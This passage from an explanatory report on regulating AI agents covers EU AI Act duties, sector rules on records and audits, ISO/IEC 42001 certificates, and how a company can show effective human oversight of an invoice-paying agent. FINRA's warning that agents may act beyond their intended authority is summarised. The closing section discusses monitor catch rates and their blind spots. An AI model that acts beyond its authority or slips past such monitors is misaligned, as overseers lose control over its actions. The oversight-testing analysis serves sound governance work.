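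Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks and work that prepares for a human assessment. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot count as preparatory, and one that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A tool that scored clerks' attention would probably be excluded from the exemption on both grounds. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council refused.

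Some duties still apply to the invoice agent. The amended Act requires providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The agent writes to suppliers, so its messages should disclose that they come from an AI system.

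EU data protection law can also apply. It restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Suspending a sole trader could be such a decision. The manufacturer already leaves suspensions to a purchasing manager, which should keep them outside the restriction if the manager actually makes the decision.

### The missing logging standards

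Article 12 leaves so much unspecified because European standards were supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

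The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, which are the subjects of Articles 12 to 14. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project that covers only logging by AI systems. As of that briefing, neither gave a company the legal presumption. If a vendor advertises logs as "compliant with EN 18229-1" based on the draft, they may not comply with the final text.

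The 2026 amendment should also reduce duplication. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission must now request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law, so that a maker of high-risk products can follow one set.

The manufacturer has little reason to wait for the final logging standard before logging what the invoice agent does. The Act's logging duty does not apply to the agent, and the manufacturer needs to be able to reconstruct payments anyway.

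### Rules in three sectors

| Text | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US bank regulators' guidance on model risk | 2011, revised 2026 | Guidance |
| FINRA's oversight report for 2026 | December 2025 | Guidance |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 on brokers' records | Amended 2022 | Binding |
| US 21 CFR Part 11 on electronic records and signatures | 1997 | Binding |
| EU Annex 11 on computerised systems in medicines manufacturing | 2011; draft revision July 2025 | Official guidelines that inspectors apply |
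| EU Annex 22 on AI in medicines manufacturing | Consultation draft, July 2025 | Not binding as a draft |
| US Sarbanes–Oxley Act, section 404 | 2002 | Binding on listed companies |
| PCAOB staff report on generative AI | July 2024 | Staff publication, not binding |
| UK Corporate Governance Code, provision 29 | Financial years from January 2026 | Comply or explain |
| FRC guidance on AI in audit | June 2025 | Guidance |

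#### Finance

The AI Act's credit-scoring entry has been a significant concern for banks, which, as DLA Piper (2026) notes, already work under strict rules on such models. In 2011, guidance from US bank regulators asked banks to list their models and have each one challenged by competent people who had not built it. The guidance defined a model mainly as a method for producing quantitative estimates. That definition fits a credit score much better than an agent that writes emails and changes records, so a bank's model-risk process may not cover every agent.

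FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that multi-step reasoning can make their results hard to trace. It suggests that firms track agents' actions, limit what agents can do and decide where a person should be involved. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing supervision rules are binding whatever technology a firm uses.

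SEC Rule 17a-4 is more specific than the AI Act about the integrity of records. A broker has to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or with a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The rule covers required business records, such as orders and certain communications, but it does not require brokers to keep every step of an agent's reasoning.

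#### Medicines

The US rule 21 CFR Part 11 comes closest to requiring the approval record described earlier. It applies to electronic records that drug makers and others keep under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. The audit trail must be secure, computer-generated and time-stamped, and changes must not obscure earlier entries. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The signature must stay linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another.

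The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and requires an audit trail of "operator entries and actions". A company using an AI agent should still record the agent's changes separately from those of employees, so that an inspector can see whether a qualified employee released a batch of medicine.

Under the EU's Annex 11, companies should consider, based on risk, recording changes and deletions with their reasons, and should review the audit trails regularly. The consultation draft of Annex 22 is much stricter about AI. In critical manufacturing applications, it allows only models that stay fixed in use and give the same output for the same input, which excludes generative AI. When a person reviews the output of a model that was tested less thoroughly, companies should keep records of that review under the draft and may have to check every output.

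That position is stricter than anything in the AI Act. It makes sense for releasing medicines, where a single error may reach thousands of patients, but an accounts department that adopted it could not use the invoice agent at all.

#### Company accounts

These rules affect the invoice agent most. If the manufacturer's shares were listed in the United States, the Exchange Act would require it to keep books that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and to have controls to ensure that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". The ladder includes both kinds of authorisation. The treasurer's decision to let the agent pay up to €1,200 is general, and a clerk's approval of one €8,600 payment is specific.

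Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act also requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. For larger companies, an outside auditor must report on those controls too. The PCAOB's auditing standard on internal control requires the auditor to test whether a control works as designed and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. This requirement is quite close to Article 26 of the AI Act, and it has applied to ordinary approvals for years.

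Under PCAOB amendments for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must also evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them in electronic form. A bank statement that the manufacturer's staff exported to a spreadsheet is therefore weaker evidence than one the bank sends directly. The same would be true of a statement that the invoice agent fetched.

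The PCAOB's 2024 staff report on generative AI mostly summarizes what audit firms and companies said about their use of it, including that people remain responsible for the work. Under provision 29 of Britain's Corporate Governance Code, boards should declare whether their material controls were effective at the end of the year, or explain why they have not made that declaration. An agent that releases most of a company's payments could well be part of a material control.

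The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025, along with a review of the six largest audit firms. The review found that the firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. An auditor who asks the manufacturer how often its clerks catch errors may have no equivalent figure for the audit firm's own software.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

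A vendor asked about these rules may respond with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard published in December 2023. The standard is for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation manages its AI. It covers risk assessment, internal audits and correction of faults, and lists possible controls, including event logging. An organisation can exclude a listed control if it justifies the decision.

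A certificate shows that an outside body examined the management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. This is useful evidence that somebody is responsible for the risks and reviews them. It does not show that a particular agent is accurate, that its policy engine blocks a forbidden payment or that its reviewers are attentive. The scope may not include the product on sale, so a buyer should read both the scope and the list of excluded controls.

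An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act, and the standard carries no presumption of conformity. The quality-management standard written for the Act is a separate document from October 2026.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including their auditors' competence in AI and the time an audit should take. A certificate from a body accredited under this standard deserves more trust than one from a consultancy that wrote its own checklist. The company still chooses and pays the certifier, which limits the certifier's independence on the scale described earlier.

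### Which rules require which records

The table maps the nine artifacts to the rules. The AI Act entries apply only to high-risk systems, and the entries for medicines and US accounts apply only to companies subject to those rules.

| Artifact | Rule that requires it | Rule it only helps to meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of agents and owners | None | AI Act, Article 26, on assigning overseers |
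| Risk assessment | AI Act, Article 9, for providers | US and UK internal-control rules |
| Permitted-level decision | None | AI Act, Article 14; US Exchange Act, on management's authorisation |
| Approval record | 21 CFR Part 11, for signed medicines records; AI Act, Article 12, for remote biometric identification | AI Act, Article 26; Sarbanes–Oxley, section 404 |
| Run log | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | FINRA's supervision rules; internal-control rules |
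| Evidence links | None | AI Act, Article 14, on interpreting output; US Exchange Act, on accurate books |
| Overrides and incidents | AI Act, Article 26, for reporting serious incidents; none for overrides | AI Act, Article 14 |
| Change history | 21 CFR Part 11, for changes to medicines records | AI Act, Articles 11 and 17, on documentation and managing changes |
| Results of control tests | Sarbanes–Oxley, section 404, for controls over financial reporting; AI Act, Article 9, for providers' tests | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |

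An artifact marked "None" can still be necessary in practice. Without the permitted-level decision, the manufacturer could not show that management had authorised the agent's small payments. But it can choose how to record that decision. A signed page in the finance manual would do as well as an entry in a specialised AI governance product, provided the payment system enforces the same limit.

Companies tend to buy logging first because the AI Act explicitly requires logs and sets a minimum retention period for them, while no rule in the table requires an autonomy ladder or an evidence link by name. A company that worked only from legal requirements could therefore keep excellent records of an agent without properly limiting what it can do.

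### Having a record and showing oversight

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A log of approvals is not enough to show this, as the 14-second approval of the bracket invoice demonstrated.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' choice between using a checklist and testing whether people catch errors. A checklist takes fewer resources, but a company can pass it with oversight that does not work. Testing gives better evidence, but the result depends on the setting, and the test may need repeating when the system changes.

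A 2013 PCAOB staff alert warned financial auditors that checking for a signature on a review provides little or no evidence that the review was effective. The auditor has to find out what the reviewer looked at, what would have prompted a question and what happened when a question arose. The alert is not about AI, but its reasoning applies easily to a clerk who clicks to approve an AI's output.

For each legal requirement, some evidence is easy to produce and some is worth more:

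| What the AI Act asks for | Easy to produce | Better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence and training | A course certificate | The clerks' catch rate on planted cases |
| Authority | A job description | Rejections of large payments that managers let stand |
| Support | A staffing plan | The number of requests each clerk handled on the busiest days |
| Awareness of automation bias | A slide in the training course | Clerks' answers when the agent is confidently wrong |
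| Ability to stop the system | A button on the screen | The time to the last tool call in a rehearsed stop |

DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing overrides, so that patterns of disagreement lead to changes in monitoring, training or the system's rules. It also finds that the AI Act and data protection law are converging on the same practical expectations, so the manufacturer could use one set of tests for both.

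A low override rate might mean that the agent is good, that clerks are inattentive, or that they fear their manager, so the company should read it alongside the results of planted cases. If clerks gave a short written reason for each override, the company could also see whether they are correcting real errors or just rewording the agent's letters.

A small company could fairly object that this is a lot of work to meet a short legal duty. It would be excessive for most systems, and Article 14 requires only measures in proportion to the risk. Running ten planted cases a month for one high-risk action is a modest amount of work, but running them for every email the agent sends would be unreasonable.

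### Whether automated monitoring counts as human oversight

The wording of Article 14 gives some support to the view that a company can comply largely by using software that monitors the agent and alerts a person when something looks wrong. The article allows measures built into the system, provides for suitable interface tools, and aims in part to help people detect anomalies. Nobody can carefully read 100,000 tool calls a month, so a person without such software could not effectively oversee the agent.

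Software also produces better evidence of coverage than a clerk does, because an authority could rerun the nightly comparison of the company's log with the bank's records but cannot reproduce how closely a clerk checked them.

The objection is that software may gradually take over the oversight, with a person kept in the process only to meet the legal requirement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to oversight by "natural persons". If a software monitor decides which actions a clerk sees, the clerk cannot catch problems in the actions it leaves out, and may lose the habit of checking. The company might then present the monitor's good results as proof of human oversight, although they measure only how well the monitor works.

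In the earlier experiments, Anthropic's check flagged 89% of dangerous commands, and participants in Yan's study blocked 53.9% of the actions referred to them. If a monitor flagged harmful actions at the first rate and only referred them to a person who blocked them at the second, the two together would stop about 48%. The rates come from different tasks, so 48% is only illustrative, but a company that reported 89% would be claiming nearly twice the protection it had. Letting the monitor block actions itself would raise the figure but make the human decision less important.

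The usual safeguard is to show the clerk a random sample of actions that the monitor passed. This keeps clerks in practice but is a poor test of the monitor. If 0.5% of actions are harmful and the monitor misses 11% of those, about one passed action in 1,800 is harmful. A clerk who checked 50 a week would see one about every eight months, and might not recognise it. Planted cases should therefore go to both the monitor and the clerk, with separate results for each.

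Automated monitoring can reasonably count as support for human oversight if the overseers can look beyond its alerts, change its rules and stop the agent without its agreement. An authority could then use the separate results to see how much of the protection comes from people. If the clerks' share were close to zero, the company would have a weak case under Article 14, even with a good automated control.
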